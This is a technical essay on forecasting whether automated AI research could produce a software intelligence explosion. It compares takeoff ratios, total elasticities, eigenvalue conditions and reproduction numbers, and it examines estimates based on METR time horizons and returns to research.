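We can't tell from r whether growth will fizzle or explode unless we also know how software was measured. Looking at r alone, a reader might predict a fizzle from the top row and a violent explosion from the bottom row.

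The explosion is also equally fast in every row. Each doubling of A takes 20% less time than the last, while each doubling of A² takes only about 10% less. But A² doubles twice whenever A doubles once, and two reductions of about 10% compound to 20%. The formula for the time to infinity gives about 2.5 years in all three cases.

This relabelling happens in practice. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that training efficiency, including improvements made after pre-training, has recently doubled every 6 months. It measures software in equivalent parallel copies and counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies, so its software doubling time is 3 months. The same progress is 4-fold growth a year in training efficiency and 16-fold in parallel copies.

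Counting software directly in units of labour simplifies the formula, because η becomes 1 and drops out. The uncertainty remains, but it moves into the growth rate and from there into r. A forecaster would make a serious mistake by multiplying an r of 3 from the bottom row by an η of 2 from the middle row. This counts the value of capability twice and gives a takeoff ratio of 3.6.

### When the measure is a logarithm

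The cancellation works for any positive power of A, such as A² or √A, but not for the logarithm of A, and many capability indices behave roughly like a logarithm.

An index could be defined to rise by one point whenever software doubles. If software grows exponentially at 3.5-fold a year, the index gains 1.81 points every year, so its graph is a straight line. Its percentage growth rate falls, because 1.81 points is 9% of 20 but only 4.5% of 40. These percentages mean very little, because the index's zero point is arbitrary.

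Software progress can appear to slow down even while it is accelerating. With a takeoff ratio of 1.8 and a β of 0.4, the growth rate of software rises as A^0.32. But the percentage growth rate of the index falls until software is about 23 times better than it was when the index was zero, then rises. Before that point, a forecaster who applied a test designed for A to the index would see a fizzle.

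Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while capabilities don't, for instance if capabilities have a hard ceiling. Their condition for capabilities includes a correction for how the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. If capability is a power of A, the elasticity is constant and the correction is zero. If capability is logarithmic in A, the elasticity keeps falling, and the correction gives the same factor of 23 as above.

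The practical remedy is to measure how many points the index gains per year, since a constant annual gain corresponds to exponential growth in A. Cunningham and colleagues similarly calibrate their model with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They use the percentage increase in research productivity for each additional point, so it doesn't matter where zero is on the index.

If A becomes infinite in a finite time, so does any index that rises with A and has no maximum. In the example, A becomes infinite after about 2.5 years, and the logarithmic index does so at the same time, although it rises less steeply. If the index starts at zero, it reaches 2.3 after one year, 7.3 after two years and about 15 after 2.4 years, and it still passes every finite value before A becomes infinite.

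Unlike an unbounded index, an index with a maximum cannot track unlimited improvement. Even if software became infinitely good, its score on a benchmark scored from 0% to 100% could not exceed 100%, and software can also reach 100% because the test has become too easy.

### Gains that grow with compute

The calculations so far assume that a software improvement cuts training compute by the same factor for models of every size. Under this assumption, a new algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a small model would also halve it for a large one.

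Suppose instead that the gain from an algorithm varies as compute^0.1. A thousandfold rise in training compute then doubles the gain, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. This doubling comes from buying more chips, with no change to the algorithm, but a record of software progress at the frontier would still include it.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, seems to bring large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute, according to Chan and colleagues. They cite *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and co-authors (2025) argue that the pace of progress depends on the scale at which one measures it. Cunningham and colleagues report the paper's figures for pre-training as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over ten years, the lower rate would improve efficiency about 58-fold and the higher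 rate about 9,500-fold.

Any part of past software progress that came from growing compute would stop if the stock of chips were fixed, so Chan and colleagues conclude that existing estimates of r are probably too high. We can see how much this might matter by starting with Greenblatt's inputs, in which software improves 3.5-fold a year and compute grows 4-fold, and removing the part of the software improvement that came from compute growth.

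| Gain varies as | Software growth without growing compute | Takeoff ratio if η = 2 | Takeoff ratio if η = 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no dependence | 3.5× a year | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| compute^0.1 | 3.0× a year | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| compute^0.2 | 2.7× a year | 1.40 | 0.98 |
| compute^0.37 | 2.1× a year | 1.06 | 0.74 |

The exponent in the bottom row follows from the two rates from Gundlach and co-authors if the whole gap between them came from frontier compute growing 4-fold a year. It is probably too pessimistic here, because their rates are for pre-training, whereas Greenblatt's 3.5 includes every part of the process, and better prompting or tools may depend less on scale. But with the converted η of 1.4, even an exponent of 0.2 brings the ratio just below 1.

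The gap between small and large scale might instead arise because researchers keep finding new algorithms that make better use of large amounts of compute, which would be more favorable to an explosion. An algorithm whose gain varies as compute^0.1 gives a factor of 2 at a thousand times the compute where it breaks even with its predecessor, and a factor of 4 at a million times. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing at the higher level would still get a factor of 4 from the next such discovery. It would lose only the further gains from old discoveries that come with more compute. Progress would then be faster at the frontier than at small scale even with a fixed stock of chips.

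Both readings can fit the same record, because a single invention like the transformer, followed by years of growing compute, looks much like a steady stream of smaller inventions. Researchers would need to compare old and new algorithms at several fixed amounts of compute to tell the two readings apart, including amounts near the frontier, where each comparison is expensive.

Holding performance fixed removes the benefit of growing compute, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the compute needed to reach the chosen level shrinks as algorithms improve, so each new comparison takes place at a smaller scale. By 2026, matching GPT-2 took a 700th of the training it took in 2019. If algorithmic improvements help less at small scale, this method understates how much they would help on a fixed stock of frontier chips, while following the moving frontier overstates it. *How quick and big would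 a software intelligence explosion be* uses this method for its 9/16 adjustment for fixed hardware, and acknowledges in a footnote that improvement might be slightly faster on a truly fixed stock. Using both that adjustment and the table above would remove the contribution from growing compute twice.

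## How is the condition written when there are several feedback loops?

The takeoff ratio covers one feedback loop, in which better software supplies more AI labour and that labour improves the software. In other loops, for example, AI researchers could help design better chips, or revenue from AI could pay for more chips. A forecaster who wants to include these loops needs a rule for combining them, because several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration might sustain it together.

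### Multiply along each path, then add the paths

Cunningham and colleagues draw the problem as a graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first is an input to the second. The strength of an arrow is an elasticity, so if 1% better software brings 1.4% more AI research labour, the arrow from software to research labour has a strength of 1.4.

The forecaster traces every path from the software level, A, to dA/dt, the amount of software added per year. Multiplying the elasticities along a path gives that path's effect, since each arrow scales the percentage change that reaches it. Adding up the paths gives the **total elasticity**, the percentage change in dA/dt caused by a 1% increase in A. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, so it rises only if dA/dt rises by a larger percentage than A. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining when the total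 elasticity is greater than 1.

The smallest graph has a single arrow, directly from A to dA/dt, which represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones when research input is fixed. The law of motion makes dA/dt proportional to E^λ × A^(1−β), so the arrow has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.6 when β is 0.4. Whenever β is above zero, the strength is below 1 and the direct loop doesn't meet the condition on its own. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software and of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found this loop too weak.

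The "core" feedback loop runs through AI capabilities. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models contribute more research. The example below uses Greenblatt's inputs, with a λ of 0.6 and the converted η of 1.4.

| Arrow | Elasticity |
| --- | --- |
| Software level to AI capabilities | 2 |
| AI capabilities to AI research labour | 0.7 |
| Research labour to research input | 0.6 |
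| Research input to software added per year | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.50. Adding the direct loop's 0.60 gives a total elasticity of 1.10, so software accelerates, though neither loop would be enough alone.

The first two numbers in the table are made up, and only their product, η = 1.4, matters. If a forecaster switched to a capability score that quadruples whenever the old one doubles, the first arrow would double to 4 and the second would halve to 0.35, leaving the product unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale affects both arrows but cancels when they are multiplied around the loop.

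Inputs that stay fixed, such as chips and human researchers, have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, so they add no path. But a shortage of them can weaken the arrows on other paths, which is how bottlenecks enter the graph.

Some abilities add no path because they don't help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the core loop. Progress in algorithms could therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness in most of the economy did not, for instance if uses outside AI research needed data that better algorithms can't supply.

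### From a sum to a product

The example's condition, written in symbols, is

(1 − β) + λ × (1 − p) × η > 1

As with Whitfill and Wu's condition, subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × (1 − p) × η > 1

This is the takeoff ratio, which is 1.26 in the example. Cunningham and colleagues follow the same two steps in their own notation and get the return to research (r) multiplied by the response of research effort to capabilities and by the response of capabilities to software.

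The sum and the product are always on the same side of 1, but they are different numbers:

total elasticity = 1 + β × (takeoff ratio − 1)

The total elasticity here is 1 + 0.4 × 0.26, or 1.10. It describes the same explosion as the takeoff ratio of 1.26, though a reader who saw the two numbers in different papers might think the second more bullish. The total elasticity also depends on how the forecaster measures software. With A² in place of A, β is 0.2 and η is 0.7, so the total elasticity falls to 1.05 while the takeoff ratio stays at 1.26. The total elasticity's excess over 1 is the exponent m, which indicates the explosion's speed on the chosen measure. An excess of 0.10 makes each doubling of A about 7% shorter than the last.

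The product is easier to match with data. Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating the weights of the research inputs from a laboratory's budget. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will shift spending until the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. For example, if 40% of the research budget goes to compute for experiments, p is 0.4. If a laboratory budgets badly, its spending shares still reflect what it believes about its inputs.

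This would be a better basis for p than Greenblatt's guess about researchers with a tenth of the compute. But the budget also has to include the compute that runs AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much laboratories spend on that compute.

### Loops that were already running

Suppose a forecaster adds a loop in which better software proportionally reduces the resources each experiment needs (a κ of 1). The new path runs from software to the number of experiments to research input, with a strength of 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This seems to raise the sum from 1.10 to 1.34.

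Adding a loop for cheaper experiments doesn't change the total if the forecaster estimates β from the historical record, which already includes the help from those experiments. Counting that help as research input raises β from 0.40 to 0.64 and weakens the direct arrow from 0.60 to 0.36. The total is then 0.36 + 0.50 + 0.24 = 1.10, as before.

The two changes cancel exactly because a steady record fixes their sum. Any loop that ran at constant strength throughout that record cancels in the same way. Only loops that start or strengthen afterwards can raise the total, such as AI replacing a human workforce that didn't grow with the software. The takeoff ratio still falls from 1.26 to 1.16 because it divides by the new β.

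### When AI also improves the chips

Adding the paths from A to dA/dt is enough when software is the only thing that accumulates. If AI also speeds up hardware research, hardware accumulates too, and each affects the other's growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. "Explosive" here means faster than exponential.

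The condition uses a matrix, or table, of elasticities, with one row for each quantity's rate of improvement and one column for each quantity's level. Cunningham and colleagues report that acceleration is self-sustaining when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. To find this eigenvalue, one can start with a small percentage change in each quantity, multiply by the matrix, and repeat with the result. After enough rounds, each multiplication changes all the values by the same factor, which is the eigenvalue. With software alone, the matrix has a single entry, the total elasticity.

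The case of software and hardware can be worked out without eigenvalues. Let H be the computation that a chip of a given price can do. If laboratories keep buying the same number of chips and η is 1, AI labour is proportional to A × H. With Greenblatt's inputs, software research then has a takeoff ratio of 0.9. For hardware, suppose the returns to research are 3 and AI labour has a weight of 0.05 in the research input, with humans supplying the rest. Multiplying these gives 0.15.

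Now suppose AI labour rises n-fold and stays there. Software can improve by a factor of n^0.9 before its growth falls back to the old rate, and chips can improve by a factor of n^0.15. Since AI labour is the product of the two, these improvements would supply n^1.05 times the original labour, which is more than the n-fold rise that produced them. The condition is therefore

software's ratio + hardware's ratio > 1

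and it gives the same answer for every n. Software misses the threshold by 0.1 and hardware by a great deal, but the two together pass.

This version is too pessimistic because it leaves out the extra experiments that better chips can run. The full matrix includes them and assumes a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.2 for hardware.

| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software added per year rises by | 0.96% | 0.60% |
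| Chip quality added per year rises by | 0.03% | 0.83% |

No entry reaches 1, but the dominant eigenvalue is 1.04. If AI did no hardware research, the 0.03 would become zero, the 0.83 would become 0.80, and the eigenvalue would fall to 0.96. A 5% contribution from AI to chip research is therefore enough to raise the eigenvalue above 1.

The eigenvalue describes the system's long-run behavior, which can differ from its early behavior. If chips start by improving 1.5-fold a year and software 3.5-fold, the growth rate of software initially rises by about 19% a year, whether or not AI helps with chip design. This is because human researchers are already improving chips, and that progress feeds into software. Without AI's help, chip progress gradually slows and software progress slows too, but only after about 12 years. Accelerating software progress during those years therefore wouldn't show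 that the loops were strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

Davidson and colleagues also ran what they describe as a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. The singularity is a feature of the equations, as in the one-loop model. The result assumes that AI already does all the software research, so it doesn't predict a calendar date. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as task automation advances fast enough.

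### Output that pays for more research

The simulation's network contains an economic loop as well as the technological one. Higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language column on the work in World Commerce Review, growth is explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Without automation, diminishing returns to capital prevent this, because each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. AI changes this by letting capital do some of the work labour used to do.

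Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to a graph in which output pays for compute and data, with only human labour fixed. They assume that additions to the stock of compute rise in proportion to output. Their result is a sum of three terms, which becomes simple if we measure capabilities by effective compute, leave out data, and let AI do all the research labour. Write y for the elasticity of output with respect to capabilities. The condition is then

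takeoff ratio + y + r × y > 1

The first term is the core loop. The second is a loop in which output pays for larger training runs, which produce more capable models and more output, even without better algorithms. In the third, output pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers, which improve the software.

With a takeoff ratio of 0.9 and an r of 1.5, the sum is 0.9 + 2.5y, which exceeds 1 only if y is above 0.04. This means a tenfold rise in effective compute would have to raise output by about 10%.

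Whether y is that high depends partly on whose output it is. Cunningham and colleagues allow it to be either a country's GDP or one company's revenue. They found little direct evidence on GDP, where AI's measured contribution is small compared with what the models can do. A company clearly can turn better models into revenue and revenue into chips. But investors fund much of laboratories' spending, so how a laboratory's budget responds also depends on what investors expect. One company can buy more chips without moving the price much, but a whole industry may not be able to.

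The economic loop is also slower than the core one, because someone has to earn or raise the money, order the chips and build the data centres. Cunningham and colleagues therefore leave it out when they turn to data. If a system meets the condition only because of the economic loop, the result isn't a software intelligence explosion, since hardware is growing too.

Nearly all of these paths go through research, so they share the parallel-effort exponent, λ. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that the conventional model predicts an explosion from historical growth rates. Those rates come from a field with thousands of researchers, and λ could be much lower if millions of AI researchers worked at once. In the first example above, a λ below about 0.48 would bring the total elasticity under 1 if nothing else changed.

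### A reproduction number for improvements

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) analyzes the threshold by following a small gain in capability through the development process. Improvements amplify if that gain leads to a larger one in the next generation of models, and die away if it leads to a smaller one. A reproduction number separates the two outcomes, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each case of a disease infects.

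Burtsev builds the number from three quantities:

- The *recursive gain*, a, is how much a rise in capability would increase later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- *Operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of this gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment to reach the next system.
- *Frontier hardness* is how fast the productivity of research falls as capability rises. It corresponds to β.

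The reproduction number is

χ × a / β

Burtsev defines the rise in capability as the average, over a fixed set of tasks, of the logarithm of how many times cheaper each task has become at the same quality and resource prices. If software has made every task n times cheaper, capability has risen by log n. Capability is then the logarithm of A, its yearly increase is the growth rate of A, and χ × a equals λ(1 − p)η. The reproduction number is the same as the takeoff ratio, and it is again 1.26 in the example.

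χ is easy to misread. Suppose reviewers throw away half of everything that AI researchers produce. It seems natural to set χ to 0.5, but twice as much AI work would still yield twice as much usable work. A constant loss lowers the pace and leaves the elasticity alone, so χ is still 1. It falls below 1 only if the wasted share grows as models improve, perhaps because the number of human reviewers stays the same. Treating a constant loss as a weaker response would repeat the kind of mistake that Greenblatt made with α, by confusing the height of a line with its slope.

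#### Above one and hardly visible

Burtsev includes a delay, τ, between an improvement and its effect on research. The delay doesn't move the threshold, but it does affect how fast a gain amplifies. Near the threshold, with R for the reproduction number and g for the growth rate of software, the yearly rate of amplification is roughly

g × β × (R − 1) / (1 + g × β × R × τ)

With Greenblatt's growth rate of 1.25, a β of 0.4, a delay of half a year, and an R of 1.05, the growth rate rises by about 2% a year. Software that was improving 3.5-fold a year would, one year later, be improving about 3.6-fold a year. Nobody would notice the change, because the estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

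More chips and researchers would make g larger and the acceleration easier to see, but only up to a point, because a gain can't be multiplied by more than R in each development cycle, however fast research goes. With an R of 1.26 and a half-year cycle, the gain grows at most 1.59-fold a year, and faster growth requires shorter cycles.

#### Below one and fast

The baseline pace of research, which depends on money, chips and people, cancels out of the reproduction number. Doubling this pace makes gains arrive twice as fast, but the remaining improvements also get harder twice as fast. Progress can therefore be very fast even when each gain leads to a smaller one.

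Burtsev illustrates both cases with a simulation. Capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, chosen to be near the median in expert surveys. Research gets harder as capability approaches the limit, while χ rises from one half towards 1. The runs differ only in the recursive gain.

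| Recursive gain | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number stays well below 1, but ASI still comes 22 years earlier than it otherwise would. Each improvement helps later research a little, and the help adds up over decades even though rising difficulty outweighs it.

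With a gain of 3, the number is above 1 only while capability goes from about 0.11 to 0.30. In Burtsev's equations, the pace of progress increases by less than 1% over that range, so a graph of capability would look like a straight line. Yet AGI arrives in little more than half the time it would take without feedback, because feedback cancels most of the slowdown. Most of this benefit comes from the number being close to 1, and crossing 1 adds almost nothing in this case.

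The dates mean little because Burtsev chose the values behind them to produce different kinds of behaviour. Burtsev says that no direct estimates exist of the recursive gain, how χ rises or how research gets harder.

#### Several laboratories

Laboratories also learn from each other by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff and sometimes using the same tools. Burtsev represents this with a matrix of reproduction numbers within and between laboratories, and the dominant eigenvalue again has to exceed 1.

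Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and a 1% capability gain at either one also leads to a 0.4% gain at the other. If both gain 1%, each gains 0.7% from its own work and 0.4% from the other's in the next round, or 1.1% in total. Together they amplify improvements, although neither would alone. The same calculation for software and hardware research gives the 1.05 in the simpler version of the chip example.

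In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open ecosystem with 20% less research effort than the reference case gets from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years. Competing blocs with 20% more effort than the reference case but weaker exchange reach AGI nine months sooner, then take 4.5 years to reach ASI. These numbers are illustrative too. A forecaster who estimates λ and β for the whole field shouldn't add exchange between laboratories separately, since the field's record already includes it.

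### How the three tests compare

| Test | What stays fixed | What forecasters need to measure | Does the number depend on the measure of software? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total elasticity, core loop (Cunningham and colleagues) | Chips, data and human researchers | How software affects further progress, directly and through capabilities | Yes |
| Dominant eigenvalue (Davidson and colleagues) | Human labour | The same for each sector, plus the effects between sectors and on output | Yes |
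| Reproduction number (Burtsev) | The baseline research effort, including people and chips | Recursive gain, the fraction that gets through, and hardness | No |

The tests can give different results because they hold different things fixed. On Greenblatt's inputs with an η of 1, software fails the first and third tests at a takeoff ratio of 0.9, but passes the second once AI does a little chip research. Two forecasters could agree on every elasticity and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion because one assumed a fixed stock of chips of fixed quality.

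None of the verdicts depends on a multiplier or, as with the takeoff ratio, on whether the forecaster uses A or a power of A. Switching between A and its logarithm, however, invalidates them. Burtsev's test works because capability is already a logarithm. With A itself, it would test whether the amount of software added per year is rising. Software with a takeoff ratio of 0.9 would then pass even though its percentage growth is falling, because with a β of 0.4 the amount added per year varies as A^0.96.

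All three tests depend on how much more research gets done when the models improve, which nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues call it the hardest of their three terms to measure and would like a randomised trial of the productivity gains from extra capability. Burtsev asks for the causal effect of AI's research ability on later research productivity, which is nearly the same thing. If a forecaster uses the same guess for it in all three tests, agreement between them isn't independent evidence.

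## Is one ratio enough when AI can do only part of the research?

The takeoff ratio treats research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that if this were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model splits research into many tasks instead. AI can do some of them, and only humans can do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so a laboratory can't easily make up for neglecting one task by doing more of another. Better software then helps research in two separate ways:

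- **Efficiency** is the amount of research work that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

These meanings differ from the everyday ones. If a model starts to write better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the gain as efficiency, because AI could already write code. This approach still assumes that, within a task, a lot of adequate work can replace a little outstanding work. The objection about Radford therefore applies to single tasks too, though Tadepalli finds the assumption easier to accept for them than for research as a whole.

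### A ceiling from humans and a ceiling from chips

Suppose σ is 0.5, human researchers supply one unit of labour, and AI supplies X units. Write u for the share of tasks that only humans can do. If the laboratory divides its labour in the best possible way, research input is

E = 1 / ((1 − u)²/X + u²)

The table gives research input as a multiple of what the humans would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10× human labour | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
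| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in AI labour, from 10 to 1,000, raises research input by only 10%. Humans still have to do half the tasks, which holds up the rest of the research. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

In the 10× column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% achieves almost nothing. The chips run the same number of AI researchers as before, and the laboratory has merely spread them over more tasks. (The formula doesn't apply to the bottom entry in that column. AI labour is so thin there that some humans go back to tasks AI could do, and research input is simply human labour plus AI labour.)

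In this example, the human ceiling is 1/u² times what the humans would achieve alone. For other values of σ, the multiple is u^(−1/(1−σ)). The ceiling rises as AI takes over tasks because the same people can concentrate on the few that remain.

### One condition for each ceiling

With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour grows as A^η, where η is the conversion exponent from the takeoff ratio. Tadepalli adds an exponent μ for capability. Each 1% improvement in software shrinks the human-only share, u, by μ%, so u varies as A^(−μ) and the human ceiling rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)).

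Whichever of AI labour and the human ceiling grows more slowly eventually determines how fast research input can grow. The law of motion then gives a growth rate that varies as

A^(λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ)) − β)

For this exponent to be positive, both of these conditions must hold:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Neither the efficiency returns nor the capability returns contain a multiplier, so both are scale-invariant. The efficiency returns equal the takeoff ratio with the compute weight set to zero, because the model has no experiments that need chips. The capability returns are new.

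Efficiency returns of 5 can't make up for capability returns of 0.9, or the other way round, because efficiency and capability raise different limits. In software and chip research, by contrast, two ratios below 1 can add up to more than 1, because better software and better chips both increase the same supply of AI labour.

In this model, progress can accelerate forever even though AI never takes over every task. Earlier, a σ below 1 put a fixed limit on research input. Here the limit keeps rising, and acceleration depends on whether it rises fast enough. Chan and colleagues likewise think the indirect evidence suggests that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. If AI did take over every task, humans would no longer limit research input, and the condition would again be a single ratio, as in Epoch AI's version.

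#### Failing the test after a sixfold acceleration

Both conditions test limiting behaviour. A laboratory can fail one of them and still speed up greatly first, because automation raises the cap that human labour puts on the pace of research long before AI labour becomes the constraint.

The next table uses efficiency returns of 0.9, which fail the condition, and capability returns of 3.45, which pass it easily. At the start, AI can do half the tasks and has 100 times as much labour as the humans. These starting values are made up, as are the values σ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and η = 1.

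| Software | Human-only share | Takeoff ratio at that point | Growth rate relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 50% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 2× | 13% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4× | 3.5% | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 9× | 0.7% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 100× | 0.007% | 0.9 | 5.1 |

Software progress becomes almost six times faster, then gradually slows. After a hundredfold improvement in software, progress is still five times faster than at the start.

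Tadepalli suggests that a regulator could rule out an explosion by holding the efficiency returns at or below 1, which means lowering them by about 6% if Tadepalli's central estimate is right. This cap would prevent endless acceleration, but it might not prevent the kind that worries people, because the returns in the example are already below 1.

### Replacing the exponents with growth rates

Nobody can observe μ or η directly, since the software level has no natural unit. Under steady growth, however, β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Efficiency grows at η times the growth rate of A, and the human-only share shrinks at μ times that rate. Substituting these gives

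efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of E

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of E)

As with the takeoff ratio, it doesn't matter whether a forecaster measures software by A or A². A, λ and β no longer appear.

Tadepalli estimates the growth rate of E from the number of staff at frontier laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. That is 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, the unit for all the rates below. Using headcount assumes that AI did little of the research during those years. If AI did a substantial part, research input grew faster than headcount, and the estimates of both returns are too high.

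#### Efficiency: four sources and one outlier

The relevant efficiency is how little compute a laboratory needs to run AI at a given level of performance. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the only one that measures this directly. The last column divides each estimate by 0.86.

| What the estimate measures | Growth rate | Weight | Efficiency returns on this estimate alone |
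| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research input brings slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

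The outlier comes from Gundlach and co-authors' work on old algorithms. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale. The 0.09 estimate reflects only the remaining gain. It seems too low for a laboratory with a fixed stock of frontier chips, because the laboratory would still benefit from new algorithms that work well at its existing scale. Excluding this estimate raises the average to 1.08 and the efficiency returns to 1.26.

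#### Capability: how long a task AI can finish

Measuring capability is harder because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time.

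The method ranks research tasks by length and assumes that an AI system with a horizon of h can do every task up to that length and none beyond it. The human-only share is then the fraction of research hours that go into tasks longer than h. Tadepalli assumes that this fraction has a Pareto tail, which means that it falls as a power of h:

human-only share is proportional to h^(−k)

The estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If tasks longer than four hours took up 40% of research time, those longer than eight hours would take up 16%, and those longer than sixteen hours 6.5%. The human-only share shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon.

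METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing on a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli credits software with only 46% of it. (Figures from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply 52%.) With a σ of 0.61, borrowed from a model of the whole economy because no estimate exists for research tasks, the result is

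capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Even with a σ of zero, where research can go no faster than its slowest task, they would be 1.35.

### How well do horizons stand in for automated research?

Tadepalli chose the faster of two trends. The slower one, in which horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, would lower the capability returns to 2.3. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would raise the returns to 4.1. But it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

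The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Spread over almost three years, that correction reduces the growth rate by only about 4%.

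#### The tail is mostly missing

The value of k is estimated from the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours. Lowering the cutoff to two hours gives a k of 0.73, and lowering it to one hour gives 0.52. A true Pareto tail would have the same k at every cutoff. In these data, doubling the horizon from one hour doesn't automate the same fraction of the remaining work as doubling it from four hours.

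Missing data could explain part of the pattern. METR estimates that 31 tasks take eight hours or more but has timed people on only five of them, and the longest timed task took 18.5 hours. Leaving out the longest tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, so the estimate of 1.31 may be too high. With a k of 0.52, the capability returns drop to 1.4, and also using the slower trend since 2019 lowers them to 0.9.

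AI can already do tasks about as long as the longest in the data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. The next few doublings of the horizon will reach lengths for which the tail of the task-length distribution is a guess.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether multiplying the horizon by a given factor is always an equal step. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and let the difficulty for AI vary freely with the time humans take. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This undermines the assumption that μ is constant, although it doesn't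 change how much work AI automated. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may have come from passing through an easy range that won't recur.

METR's tasks are also tidier than research. The average task has 3.2 of the 16 kinds of messiness that METR scores. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Horizons may grow more slowly on tasks such as choosing which experiment to run.

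#### Success fades instead of stopping

No model completes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Tadepalli supports the cutoff with Ord's earlier hypothesis that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. But under that hypothesis the success rate falls gradually, from 71% at half the horizon to 50% at the horizon and 25% at twice the horizon.

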